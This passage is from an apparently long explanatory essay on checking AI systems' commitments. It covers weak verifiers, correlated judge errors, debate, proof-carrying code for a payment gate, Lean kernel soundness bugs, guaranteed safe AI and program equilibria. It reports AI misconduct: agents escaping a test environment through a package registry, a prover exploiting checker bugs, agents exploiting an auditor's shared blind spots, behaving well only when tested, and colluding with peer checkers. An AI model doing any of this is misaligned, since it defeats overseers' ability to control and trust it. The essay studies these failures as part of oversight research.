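| GPQA | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 77% | 84.2% | 52.2% |
| GPQA | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 43% | 97.6% | 62.8% |
| HLE | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31% | 15.2% | 22.3% |
| HLE | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67% | 41.4% | 37.1% |
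| HLE | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 59.0% | 31.0% |

On GPQA, a verifier's acceptance was a useful sign that an answer was right. On HLE, the answers Sonnet accepted were about as likely to be right as the others, and the answers Haiku accepted were right less often than the others. Sedoc and colleagues argue that Haiku could challenge an answer only where it knew something about the subject, so it accepted answers it couldn't evaluate at all. The strongest pair still separated right answers from wrong ones on HLE, so the failure came from the verifier's limits, not from HLE itself.

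Under the effective verifier condition, the verifier must be able to confirm valid replies and spot errors before it reaches a fatigue limit of T rounds. If it misses a false claim in each round with probability at most *q*, it misses the claim in all T rounds with probability at most *q*^T, which shrinks quickly as T grows if *q* is below 1. For a verifier that knows nothing about the subject, *q* is 1, so *q*^T stays at 1 however many questions it asks.

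More rounds can also hurt an honest prover. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) gives a lower bound on the chance that a human verifier accepts after K rounds with an honest prover:

$$\prod_{m=1}^{K} a_m c_m$$

Here *a*ₘ bounds the chance that the prover's reply in round *m* is adequate, and *c*ₘ bounds the chance that the person handles that round correctly. If their product is 0.95 in every round, the guarantee after 20 rounds is only 36%. The framework becomes a standard interactive proof only under further conditions. One is that the verifier follows an efficient randomised procedure, which few people do when they argue with a chatbot.

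Asking Sonnet each GPQA question eight times and keeping only unanimous answers covered 72% of the questions with 91.5% accuracy. This was better than questioning by Haiku, but it took eight model calls instead of about three. In the GPQA tests, the prover always defended the answer it considered best. Sedoc and colleagues say that a strategic prover could defeat the method, so it is a way to catch honest mistakes.

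### When the judges share an error

Taking the majority vote of several unreliable judges improves accuracy when their errors are independent and each judge is right more than half the time. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If the judges are always right or wrong together, the majority is right 60% of the time, the same as a single judge. Voting reduces accuracy on questions that judges usually get wrong. If 101 independent judges are each right only 40% of the time on a kind of question, the majority is right about 2% of the time.

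Repeated votes by one model tend to share the same errors, so extra votes add little information. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, asked the small model Qwen3-1.7B to choose the better of two responses in 419 deliberately misleading cases. One vote was right 46.3% of the time, a majority of three 47.5% and a majority of five 48.2%. In juries made of copies of one Qwen3 model, the correlation between errors was at least 0.94. By a standard formula, *n* votes with correlation ρ carry about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent votes. With ρ = 0.95, five votes are equivalent to about 1.04 independent votes, and 101 votes to about 1.05.

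Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent. In Carro and colleagues' experiment, discussion improved panels of seven judges that used different models, from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it did not improve panels that used a single model. The mixed panels also had varied personas, so mixing models may not have caused the improvement.

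Shared errors are more dangerous when an agent is under pressure to win approval, because it will tend to find them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that such pressure concentrates an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them. If the auditor is too easily reassured by well-presented accounts, an agent trained to win her approval may learn to pick suppliers that have them. If it does, all 459 spot checks will pass, because she makes the same mistake every time.

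The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025) proposes a partial defence. It assumes that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. In a debate, the opponent may choose up to that fraction of questions and overturn the human answers to them. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, the first debater can win only with an argument that survives whichever answers the opponent overturns.

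It is hard to decide which set of cases ε should be a fraction of. The auditor may be wrong about 1% of ordinary suppliers, mostly firms with complicated foreign ownership. If the debaters keep bringing her firms of that kind, she could be wrong about most of the cases she sees. A commenter on the post also asked how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with, and pointed out that the answers relevant to one dispute may be such a small fraction of all questions that the opponent could overturn every one of them without exceeding ε.

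The post's author replied that a larger team of experts with more time can sometimes supply better answers for comparison. For commitment (c), the company could have such a team re-examine a sample of the suppliers that the agent brings to the auditor, since a sample of ordinary suppliers might not include the kinds she misjudges. The company would still not detect mistakes that the experts and the auditor both make.

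## Can a program come with a proof that it keeps the commitment?

The company doesn't need a judge to check commitment (a), never to pay out over £10,000 without a human signature. The rule can be written as an exact formula, so the supplier can prove mathematically that its software obeys it, and the company can have a machine check the proof. In sum-check, the honest prover might have to add up 2^300 terms to establish such a claim, because it has to work with whatever program it is given. But a supplier that writes its own program can write one whose properties are easy to prove.

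Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, worked out how an operating system could accept programs from strangers on these terms. Necula (1997), in *Proof-Carrying Code*, describes the method for untrusted programs in general:

1. The host, which is the computer that will run the program, publishes a safety policy, such as which parts of its memory a program may read.
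2. The producer writes a program together with a formal proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The host works out, from the program it has received, the formula that the proof must establish. A small checker then goes through the proof step by step.
4. If the proof passes, the host runs the program.

The host doesn't need to trust the producer, consult a third party or use cryptography. If someone alters the program in transit, the formula usually changes too. Either the old proof no longer fits, or the altered program still satisfies the policy. Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages to let through, and the host needed 1 to 3 milliseconds to check each proof.

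As with Ciliberto and colleagues' Airlock, the side that wants approval does the hard work of finding the proof. The checker only confirms that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. So the company benefits from a stronger supplier, which can find harder proofs for the same checker to test.

### Proving a gate instead of the agent

The supplier could hardly prove (a) about the agent itself. The agent's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody knows a short proof that no message could make it attempt a large payment. There may be no such proof, because some message may well make it attempt one.

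The supplier can instead put a small program, a gate, between the agent and the bank. The Airlock demands a new proof with every action, but for a rule this simple one proof about the gate is enough. With amounts in pounds, the gate's rule is:

```
on receiving payment request p:
    if amount(p) <= 10000 or signed(p):
        add p to the ledger L and send it to the bank
    else:
        refuse p
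```

To cover every possible run, an engineer looks for an invariant, a property that holds at the start and that no step destroys. Here it is

$$\forall p\in L:\quad \mathrm{amount}(p)\le 10{,}000\ \lor\ \mathrm{signed}(p)$$

Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$*, describe the three facts that such a proof has to establish. For the gate they are:

- The ledger starts empty, so the invariant holds at the start.
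- Each request either leaves the ledger unchanged or adds a payment that has passed the test, so the invariant still holds afterwards.
- A ledger that satisfies the invariant contains no large unsigned payment.

By induction, the ledger never contains one, however many requests arrive. Like the Airlock's guarantee, this holds even if the agent is malicious. (Rice's theorem rules out a general method for deciding such questions about every program, but not a proof about this one.)

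The proof covers only payments that go through the gate. Kang and Kim point out that a monitor contains a program only if every way out passes through it. In their example, from July 2026, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested the environment, but the agents got out through the environment's package registry, a software download service with limited internet access.

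The company therefore has to find every other way money can leave, including payment cards, direct debits and a clerk who will enter a transfer requested by email. It could arrange for the bank to accept only instructions that carry a secret key, and give that key only to the gate. It would then have to trust the bank's systems and whatever protects the key, and make sure the program that is running is the gate it checked.

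A gate can only block actions, so it can't make the agent answer a complaint. For (b), the company would need a different small program, perhaps one that forwards any complaint still open after 30 days to staff. An engineer could prove that this program forwards every such complaint as long as its clock and the mail server work, but not that staff will reply.

### From 20 years of work to a few days

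Engineers write such proofs in a proof assistant, a program for stating definitions, theorems and proofs in a formal language. A small core of the program, called the kernel, checks every step. Two widely used proof assistants are Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq).

The best-known verified programs are much larger than the gate. seL4, the core of an operating system, has about 8,700 lines of C code. In 2009 its developers completed a proof that the code meets its specification. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took roughly 20 person-years. Engineers have since used seL4 in unmanned military helicopters. CompCert, a compiler that translates C code into machine instructions, comes with a proof that the translation preserves the program's meaning. A University of Utah team tested C compilers on random programs and found translation errors in every one. CompCert's errors were all in parts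 that the proof didn't cover.

Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, reports that verified code is still so expensive to write that companies rarely use it in production. AI is reducing the cost. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026), the programming agent Claude Code proved one stage of a compiler correct, writing about 6,000 lines of proof. Researchers guided it and reviewed its work but wrote none of the proof. The template was a comparable proof of about 4,200 lines that had taken human experts several months.

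*Lean*, a talk by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), describes a general-purpose AI that rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every input.

AI can also help update a proof when its program changes. *AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) describes using the programming agent Codex to repair proofs about a garbage collector, which reclaims memory that a program no longer needs. A new feature had made one of the original assumptions false. A company whose supplier updates the gate in March would need a similar repair before relying on the new version.

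### Machines checking mathematics

In mathematics, simple programs already check proofs by a model that few people can keep up with. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical papers by an unreleased model. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about formal mathematics, about 45% of them came with Lean code. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. Lean's kernel would have rejected the faulty step, because the next line wouldn't have followed from it.

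The proofs can be far longer than anyone could read. According to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026), the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

Checking a proof of that size takes a large computer, even though each step is simple. Anthropic asked the Xena blog's author to examine the Fermat proof. The author's machine soon ran out of memory, and the code compiled only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The gate's proof would fit on a page, so the company could check it on a laptop.

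### Bugs in the checker

A kernel is a program too, and it may have bugs that let a prover get an invalid proof of a false theorem past it. Such bugs are called soundness errors. Tristan Stérin had Claude Opus 4.6 search proof assistants for bugs, and it found seven soundness errors in Rocq. It found none in Lean's official kernel, but it did find some less serious bugs, including cases where Lean rejected valid proofs.

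Others soon found soundness errors in Lean's kernel as well. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, which states that if you repeatedly halve a number when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd, you always reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof only because of a bug that could have let anyone prove anything, including that a faulty gate is safe.

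De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof also passed a week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker written in another programming language. The two checkers had unrelated bugs, and the disproof exploited both. Lean's kernel failed to inspect a certain expression, while nanoda inspected it but missed a different error. nanoda's developer had already fixed his bug, so an up-to-date copy would have rejected the disproof.

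Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, questioned the value of independent checkers, saying he knew of no case in which one had caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. Two days later de Moura reported that an AI specialised in cybersecurity had found more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda, an independent checker, had caught all of them. The AI found these mistakes through a deliberate search rather than through false theorems that people had already accepted, so they don't quite meet Paulson's challenge. They are still good evidence that a second checker blocks many attacks.

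A second checker protects less against a determined prover than against accidents, because a prover that knows a bug in each checker can design one proof to exploit both, while an accidental error would have to get past both by chance. A prover can also use bugs without looking for them. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) examined proofs by a small model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, that an older version of Lean had accepted. When the model wrote whole proofs at once, 4 of its successes relied on a known bug with the smaller of two search budgets, and 8 with the larger. A more efficient search method raised these numbers to 11 and 19. To find these cases, the researchers had Lean list what each proof assumed, and they removed any that depended on a placeholder for a missing proof.

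According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026), Lean now comes with four extra checkers. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under heavy human supervision, and proved that the theorems it accepts can't contradict one another. con-leche can check Lean's 2.5-million-line main library in about 100 seconds. But con-leche's own proof relies on the official kernel, which checked it, and on the assumption that set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler or in the runtime, the software that supports con-leche while it runs, could also make it go wrong. So the developers translated it into another programming language and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm, to make it unlikely that both versions would fail in the same way.

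These precautions protect the proof but not the rest of the verified program's trusted base. In one program with proofs in Lean, a bug hunter found two errors, both outside the code that the proofs covered. One was a vulnerability to denial-of-service attacks, which no specification had ruled out. The other was a memory error in Lean's runtime.

The logic itself is a smaller worry. Suppose someone proved that the gate couldn't make a large unsigned payment when in fact it could. As Kang and Kim explain, the same logic could also prove that the payment happens, by following the run step by step, so the logic would contradict itself. To trust the proof, the company therefore only has to assume that the logic is consistent. Every other proof in the system depends on the same assumption, which logicians have studied for a century.

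### Proving the wrong theorem

A proof can be correct and still be about the wrong statement. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are positive whole numbers and *n* is at least 3. The Xena post gives a version in Lean that looks right but applies to the natural numbers, which in Lean include 0. This version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

This version is false, so a sound kernel would reject any attempted proof, and somebody would notice. A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) describes checks for trivially true statements in Lean test sets and for traps in Lean's arithmetic. Subtracting natural numbers in Lean, for example, never gives a result below 0, so 2 − 3 = 0. If an engineer wrote the rule "balance − payment ≥ 0" with natural numbers, every payment would satisfy it,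 however large. The supplier could then give a valid proof that the agent follows the rule, even if the agent could overdraw the account.

The payment gate described above has a similar gap. Suppose a manager signs a £50,000 payment and the agent submits the same signed request ten times. All ten entries in the ledger are signed, so the invariant holds while £500,000 leaves the account. No proof checker would detect this, because the original rule doesn't forbid repeated requests. Closing the gap requires giving every payment its own number, covered by the signature, and having the gate refuse repeated numbers.

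Readers of OpenAI's papers have to watch for the same problem. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is Corollary 5.4, a more limited result. OpenAI didn't claim that the code covered everything, but someone who saw only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it did.

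Comparing the statements can take a lot of work. Axiom, an AI company, has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the Xena author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The author considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that the statement is right, presumably because a garbled version would probably be false.

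That reasoning works less well for commitments, because a supplier that wants its proof to pass has a reason to choose definitions that make the theorem easy to prove. The company should write the specification itself or hire someone independent to do it, and keep it short enough to read. The gate's invariant is one line, but someone also has to read the definition of "signed".

A formal proof also doesn't confirm the explanation that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a true statement about a polynomial with a wrong proof, which factored *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write the argument in Lean. It returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). They also compared the paper and the Lean code for OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. In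 one step, the paper's estimate uses four extra derivatives and the code's uses five, because the arguments differ. The Lean code establishes the theorem but not the written argument. For (a), the company mainly needs the theorem. But if it later changes the gate based on the supplier's explanation, it is relying on something nobody has checked.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The payment gate controls one kind of action. A much broader proposal appeared in 2024 in *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, by David Dalrymple and 16 co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. They wanted AI systems to come with guarantees about their effects on the world, built from three parts:

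- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which produces a proof, open to audit, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

The guarantee can be a probability, such as an upper limit on the chance of harm. In the payments example, the world model is the list of ways money can leave the company, and the specification is the £10,000 rule.

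ARIA, a British research agency, put £59 million behind a programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. The verifier has benefited most from recent progress, because AI has made proofs much easier to produce. The leading projects still concern software with clear boundaries. De Moura (2026), in another talk titled *Lean*, describes one that aims to verify the protocol and code of the messaging service Signal. Proving that a general-purpose agent will do no harm in a hospital would also require a model of the patients and staff, which better proof-finding doesn't provide.

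The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that no adequate formal model of the physical world exists. Engineers can describe a processor exactly enough to prove things about it, but they can't do the same for a hospital or a market. If the model leaves something out, the proof remains valid and the harm can still happen. Kang and Kim argue that the same would have happened in the July break-in. OpenAI's tests treated the package registry as a way to fetch software, but it could also be made to send requests to other servers. A proof that relied on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped. A capable agent makes the problem worse because it may search for situations in which the model is wrong.

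One reply is that a model can include everything that could happen instead of predicting what will. The gate's proof, for example, assumes that the agent could send any request. A model can treat customers, suppliers and hackers the same way. Engineers can also state the model's assumptions openly, monitor them during operation, and shut the system down if one fails.

Engineers can prove that a program keeps its commitment when the program affects the world through a few known channels, as a payment gate does. Broader promises, such as never harming a customer, also depend on how people behave. If the engineers' model lets people do anything, almost any action by the agent could end badly, so little can be proved. To prove more, the engineers have to assume more about people's behavior, and they can't be nearly as sure of those assumptions as of the gate's code.

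## Can two agents trust each other by reading each other's code?

So far the agent's commitments have been unconditional. But two agents that trade may each be willing to keep a promise only if the other does too. Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent each hold something worth 1 to their own side and 2 to the other. Each must decide whether to send it (cooperate) or keep it (defect), without seeing what the other does. The buyer's payoff comes first in each cell.

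| | Seller cooperates | Seller defects |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Buyer defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Whatever the other agent does, an agent gets 1 more by defecting, so two self-interested agents both defect and get 1 each, when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. They play only once, so neither can punish the other later.

Now suppose each side submits a program that reads the other's source code before choosing. The simplest conditional commitment is a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both sides submit it, each gets 2, and a side that switches to any other program gets at most 1 because its opponent defects. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz coined the term "program equilibrium" for a pair of programs where neither side can gain by replacing its own. He also proved that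 program equilibria can produce any achievable payoffs that give each player at least as much as the others could hold it down to, a theorem that Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer restate in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024).

But a program that cooperates only with exact copies is brittle. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make both defect. Writing one in Python and the other in C++ has the same effect. If a buyer and a seller hired different programmers, their programs would almost never cooperate.

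### Cooperating on the basis of a proof

In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues replaced the comparison of texts with a search for a proof. Their program FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. As long as its axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

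Two FairBots cooperate when they meet. This is not obvious, because each seems to be waiting for the other, so one might expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. When Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what would happen, none of them at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument. The cooperation follows from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

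Let T be a formal system that includes the usual axioms of arithmetic. Write T ⊢ A for "T proves A", and □A for the same claim expressed as a formula inside T. Löb's theorem is

$$\text{if } T\vdash(\Box A\to A),\ \text{ then } T\vdash A$$

The formula □A → A means "if A is provable in T, then A is true". By Löb's theorem, T can prove this formula only if it can prove A itself. If A is "0 = 1", for example, the formula amounts to "T is consistent". A consistent T can't prove "0 = 1", so it can't prove its own consistency either, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

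The proof of Löb's theorem uses a self-referential sentence ψ, which T proves equivalent to □ψ → A. If T proved ψ, it would prove □ψ → A. It would also prove □ψ, because whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence is provable, and so it would prove A. This reasoning can be formalized in T, which gives □ψ → □A. Combined with the premise □A → A, this yields □ψ → A, which is equivalent to ψ. So T proves ψ, and therefore A.

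Now take two FairBots, F₁ and F₂, perhaps by different programmers. Let A be "F₁ cooperates with F₂" and B be "F₂ cooperates with F₁". T proves each of these lines:

1. □A → B and □B → A, because each program cooperates if it can prove that the other does.
2. (□A and □B) → (A and B), from line 1.
3. □(A and B) → (□A and □B), because a proof of both statements yields a proof of each.
4. □(A and B) → (A and B), from lines 2 and 3.
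5. A and B, from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate. The derivation uses only the rule that the programs follow, so the details of their code don't matter.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get a payoff of 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot defects against that program and gets the 3. It cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

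A program's default action, which it takes when its proof search fails, can greatly affect its payoff. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a trusting program that defects if it can prove that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. It is FairBot with the two actions exchanged. Exchanging the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so when FairBot meets the trusting program with the same limit on proof length, their searches succeed or fail together. If both succeeded, FairBot would have proved that its opponent cooperates, but the opponent would defect, which is impossible in a sound system. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects while the trusting program cooperates and gets 0.

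Two trusting programs defect against each other if they can search far enough, as the five-line derivation shows when cooperation and defection are swapped. Duclaux and colleagues checked their results in Lean. A company that relies on an agent unless somebody proves it unsafe is in much the same position as a trusting program, because the lack of such a proof doesn't show that the agent is safe.

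### What searching and simulating cost

No algorithm can decide in general whether a statement has a proof of any length, so FairBot as described above isn't a program that anyone could run. Critch's version looks only for proofs of at most *k* characters. Write □ₖA for "A has a proof of at most *k* characters", and let p(*k*) be a statement that depends on *k*. Critch proved that, for some threshold *k̂*,

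$$\text{if } T\vdash\forall k\,\bigl(\Box_{f(k)}\,p(k)\to p(k)\bigr),\ \text{ then } T\vdash\forall k>\hat k\;\, p(k)$$

provided that *f* grows fast enough, which for an efficient proof system means faster than log *k*. If p(*k*) is "FairBot with limit *k* cooperates with itself", it follows that two copies cooperate whenever *k* is above the threshold. If *k* is too small for any proof, both defect. The result extends to different programs with different limits, as long as each searches further when its opponent's code is longer.

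The search can be enormous, since a 50-character alphabet allows about 10^170 texts of 100 characters. A good search method may find a proof quickly if there is one, but FairBot can correctly defect only after ruling out every proof within its limit.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) proposes running the opponent's program instead of proving things about it. If two programs always ran each other, they would never finish. So the proposed program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent and copies the result. When two of these programs play each other, the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that cooperates outright, and every program further up the chain copies that move. On average the chain contains 1/ε programs, or ten if ε = 0.1.

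An unconditional defector gets 3 from this program with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 2ε. Mutual cooperation gives each agent 2, so the program deters defection as long as ε is at most 1/2. Oesterheld (2022) proved in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that the program also cooperates with FairBot, whereas a program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would cooperate with neither of them.

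Simulation gets harder with three players because each program has to run two others. Each run then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so the process may never end if ε is below 1/2. Cooper and colleagues give all the programs the same random numbers, so the simulations all stop at the same depth. They also proved that without shared random numbers, simulation can't achieve all the outcomes that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

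### When one agent is much stronger

A weak program can't finish simulating a strong one that uses more computing time than the weak one has, and its limit on proof length may be below Critch's threshold. If both methods fail, it defects even against an honest partner. This protects it from being cheated, but both sides lose the benefit of the trade.

Differences in axioms can also prevent cooperation, even between programs with unlimited time to search. Barasz and colleagues describe variants of FairBot that reason from a chain of extra axioms, each stating that the system before it is consistent. They report that if a program of the type they study defects against an unconditional defector, it also fails to cooperate with these variants when the chain is long enough.

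If the weak program can check a proof but can't find one, the strong program can do the search. The weak program cooperates only if it receives a valid proof that the strong program will cooperate. The strong program reads the weak program's code to confirm this, then looks for a proof of the statement "I will cooperate with this opponent". If it finds one, it sends the proof and cooperates. Because the strong program follows this rule, it is provable that if the statement is provable, then it is true. By Löb's theorem, a proof of the statement should therefore exist.

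This arrangement protects both sides because the weak program cooperates only if it receives a valid proof, and the strong one only after sending one. The weak program now only has to check the proof, which Critch expects to take time roughly proportional to the proof's length in a well-designed system. The arrangement is proof-carrying code with a condition attached, and it fails if the proof is too long for the weak program to read. To settle a single decision, the strong agent could instead run its own program on the case and give a doubly efficient proof of the result.

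### Paying to look

A client who can simulate an agent may still prefer not to pay for it. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) gives the example of Alice, who has $100,000 in savings. An AI assistant from a company called Bobble could use the money to make a $50,000 profit, which she and Bobble would split, or steal all $150,000. Alice can refuse the deal, trust the assistant blindly, or pay a programmer $7,000 to simulate it and find out what it will do.

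If Alice always paid for the simulation, Bobble would have no reason to cheat, and she could then save the fee. If she never paid, Bobble would cheat. In the equilibrium where they do business, both sides therefore act partly at random:

- Bobble's assistant steals with probability 7%. Blind trust then costs Alice 7% of $100,000 on average, exactly the price of the simulation.
- Alice trusts blindly with probability 1/6 and simulates otherwise. Stealing then earns Bobble a sixth of $150,000 on average, or $25,000, the same as honesty.

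Compared with no deal, Alice gains $16,250 on average and Bobble gains $25,000. If the simulation cost $1,000, the probability of theft would fall to 1%, but Alice would simulate just as often. In another equilibrium, she expects theft and refuses the deal without simulating. If somebody paid her to simulate, and paid slightly more than the fee, she would always do it and Bobble would always cooperate.

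Kovařík and colleagues prove that easy simulation can benefit both sides when the only obstacle to a deal is distrust of the party being simulated. It can also harm both sides. Suppose two partners plan to keep their profits in an account, and one of them chooses the password. If the other partner can simulate that choice, they can learn the password and steal the money, so the partnership never starts.

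In Alice's case, the simulation reveals exactly what the robot assistant will do. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens if it reveals only probabilities. Trusting the robot now earns Alice $20,000 if it is honest and loses her $100,000 if it isn't, and simulating it costs $2,000. Once she has paid that fee, she will trust any robot that is honest more than 83.3% of the time, because she expects to profit from the deal. The robot's owner therefore has no reason to make it more honest than that. But at 83.3% Alice's expected profit is zero, so she can't recover the fee, and she refuses the deal without simulating.

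Simulation becomes useful again if Alice has a safer option, such as a deal that would earn her $10,000 with only $25,000 at risk. The owner then has to keep the robot honest about 88% of the time, or Alice will choose the safer deal. That level of honesty leaves her enough profit to pay for the simulation.

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a company that tests one may learn only how often it breaks a commitment. The company could ask the supplier to fix the random numbers beforehand, but it would then have to make sure that the model uses them.

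### Approving a successor

During its year of service, an agent may be replaced by a more capable version, perhaps one it helped design. The agent can't predict everything its successor will do, because then it would already be about as capable, so it has to approve the successor on general grounds. Researchers call this problem Vingean reflection, after the writer Vernor Vinge. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *New report* (2015) announces a paper on it by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

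Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve successors much like themselves, and found that Löb's theorem gets in the way. Suppose an agent acts only if T proves the action safe, and wants to build a successor that follows the same rule:

1. Before building it, the agent must prove that every action the successor might take is safe.
2. The agent knows only that the successor will take an action *a* if T proves *a* safe.
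3. So for every such *a*, T must prove □Safe(*a*) → Safe(*a*).
4. By Löb's theorem, T must then already prove Safe(*a*) for every such *a*.

The agent could therefore approve a successor only if it could already prove each of the successor's possible actions safe. This difficulty is called the Löbian obstacle. The agent can avoid it by giving the successor a weaker formal system that T can prove sound. But each generation then has a weaker system than the last, even though the successors are meant to be more capable.

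The obstacle applies to agents that demand proof. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) notes that it doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and sketches conditions under which such agents would preserve their properties in their successors. However, the post *Prediction Based Robust Cooperation* points out that replacing proofs with probabilistic predictions also removes the argument that makes two FairBots cooperate.

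The company is in a better position than the agent because it can assume from outside that T is sound, as people do when they rely on a proof checker. For commitment (a), the £10,000 rule, the company can also avoid the question, because the proof about the payment gate still holds if the supplier installs a cleverer agent in March.

### Do interactive proofs remove the obstacle?

Since a weak verifier can check a strong prover's claims, the original agent could perhaps stay in charge by having the successor propose each action and prove interactively that it is safe. This avoids the obstacle for individual actions, but an ordinary proof would too. If the successor supplies a proof in T that an action is safe, the original agent can check the proof, learn that T proves the action safe, and act on that without first proving that everything T proves is true.

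Interactive proofs also let a verifier check claims that have no short proof. They don't require trust in the successor's reasoning either, because T can prove sum-check's error bound, which is a fact about polynomials. But someone still has to define "safe" formally, and the computation required of an honest prover may be infeasible.

The obstacle returns if the original agent wants to hand over control to a successor. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) distinguishes permission for a particular action from general permission to delegate. To give general permission, the original agent has to affirm in advance that all of its successor's judgements will be correct. Interactive proofs of individual actions don't establish this, so the original agent has to keep checking for as long as its successor acts.

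The successor must also be unable to alter the checker. If the successor proposes a new checker that accepts anything T proves safe, the original agent can't prove in T that the new checker is sound, for the same reason it couldn't approve the successor. The suggestion therefore makes it more feasible to supervise a stronger successor, but the original agent can't stop supervising.

### Code that nobody can understand

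Barasz and colleagues warn that their setting is artificial, above all because it assumes a perfectly reliable exchange of source code. Each side needs evidence that the code it reads is the code that will run, and must be able to work out what that code does. Trained neural networks aren't readable in this way, even to someone who has all their weights. Cooper and colleagues prefer simulation partly because proving things about a large network's output may be difficult or impossible. But a simulation shows only what the network does in the situations somebody tries.

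Suppose each player sees so little of the other's program that either can swap its own for one that looks the same to the opponent but takes whatever action the player wants. Duclaux and colleagues prove that if neither player chooses its program at random, the possible outcomes are the same as in the game without code-reading. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this means both sides defect. Tests have the same weakness whenever an agent can tell a test from a real case, because it can behave well in the tests and do as it likes elsewhere.

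Duclaux and colleagues found that greater transparency led to more cooperation in their simulated Prisoner's Dilemmas. They warn that this could lead two agents that are supposed to check each other to collude. A company that uses two agents in a debate therefore has a reason to stop them from reading each other's code, even though it would like to read both itself.

Unreadable agents can write short programs to act for them. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had language models write programs to play against each other, and both cooperative and deceptive strategies emerged. The buyer and seller in the example could use such programs to make their exchange, and each could demand a proof about the other's program. The proofs wouldn't cover anything the agents did outside those programs.

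## What do zero-knowledge proofs show, and could a stronger agent forge them?

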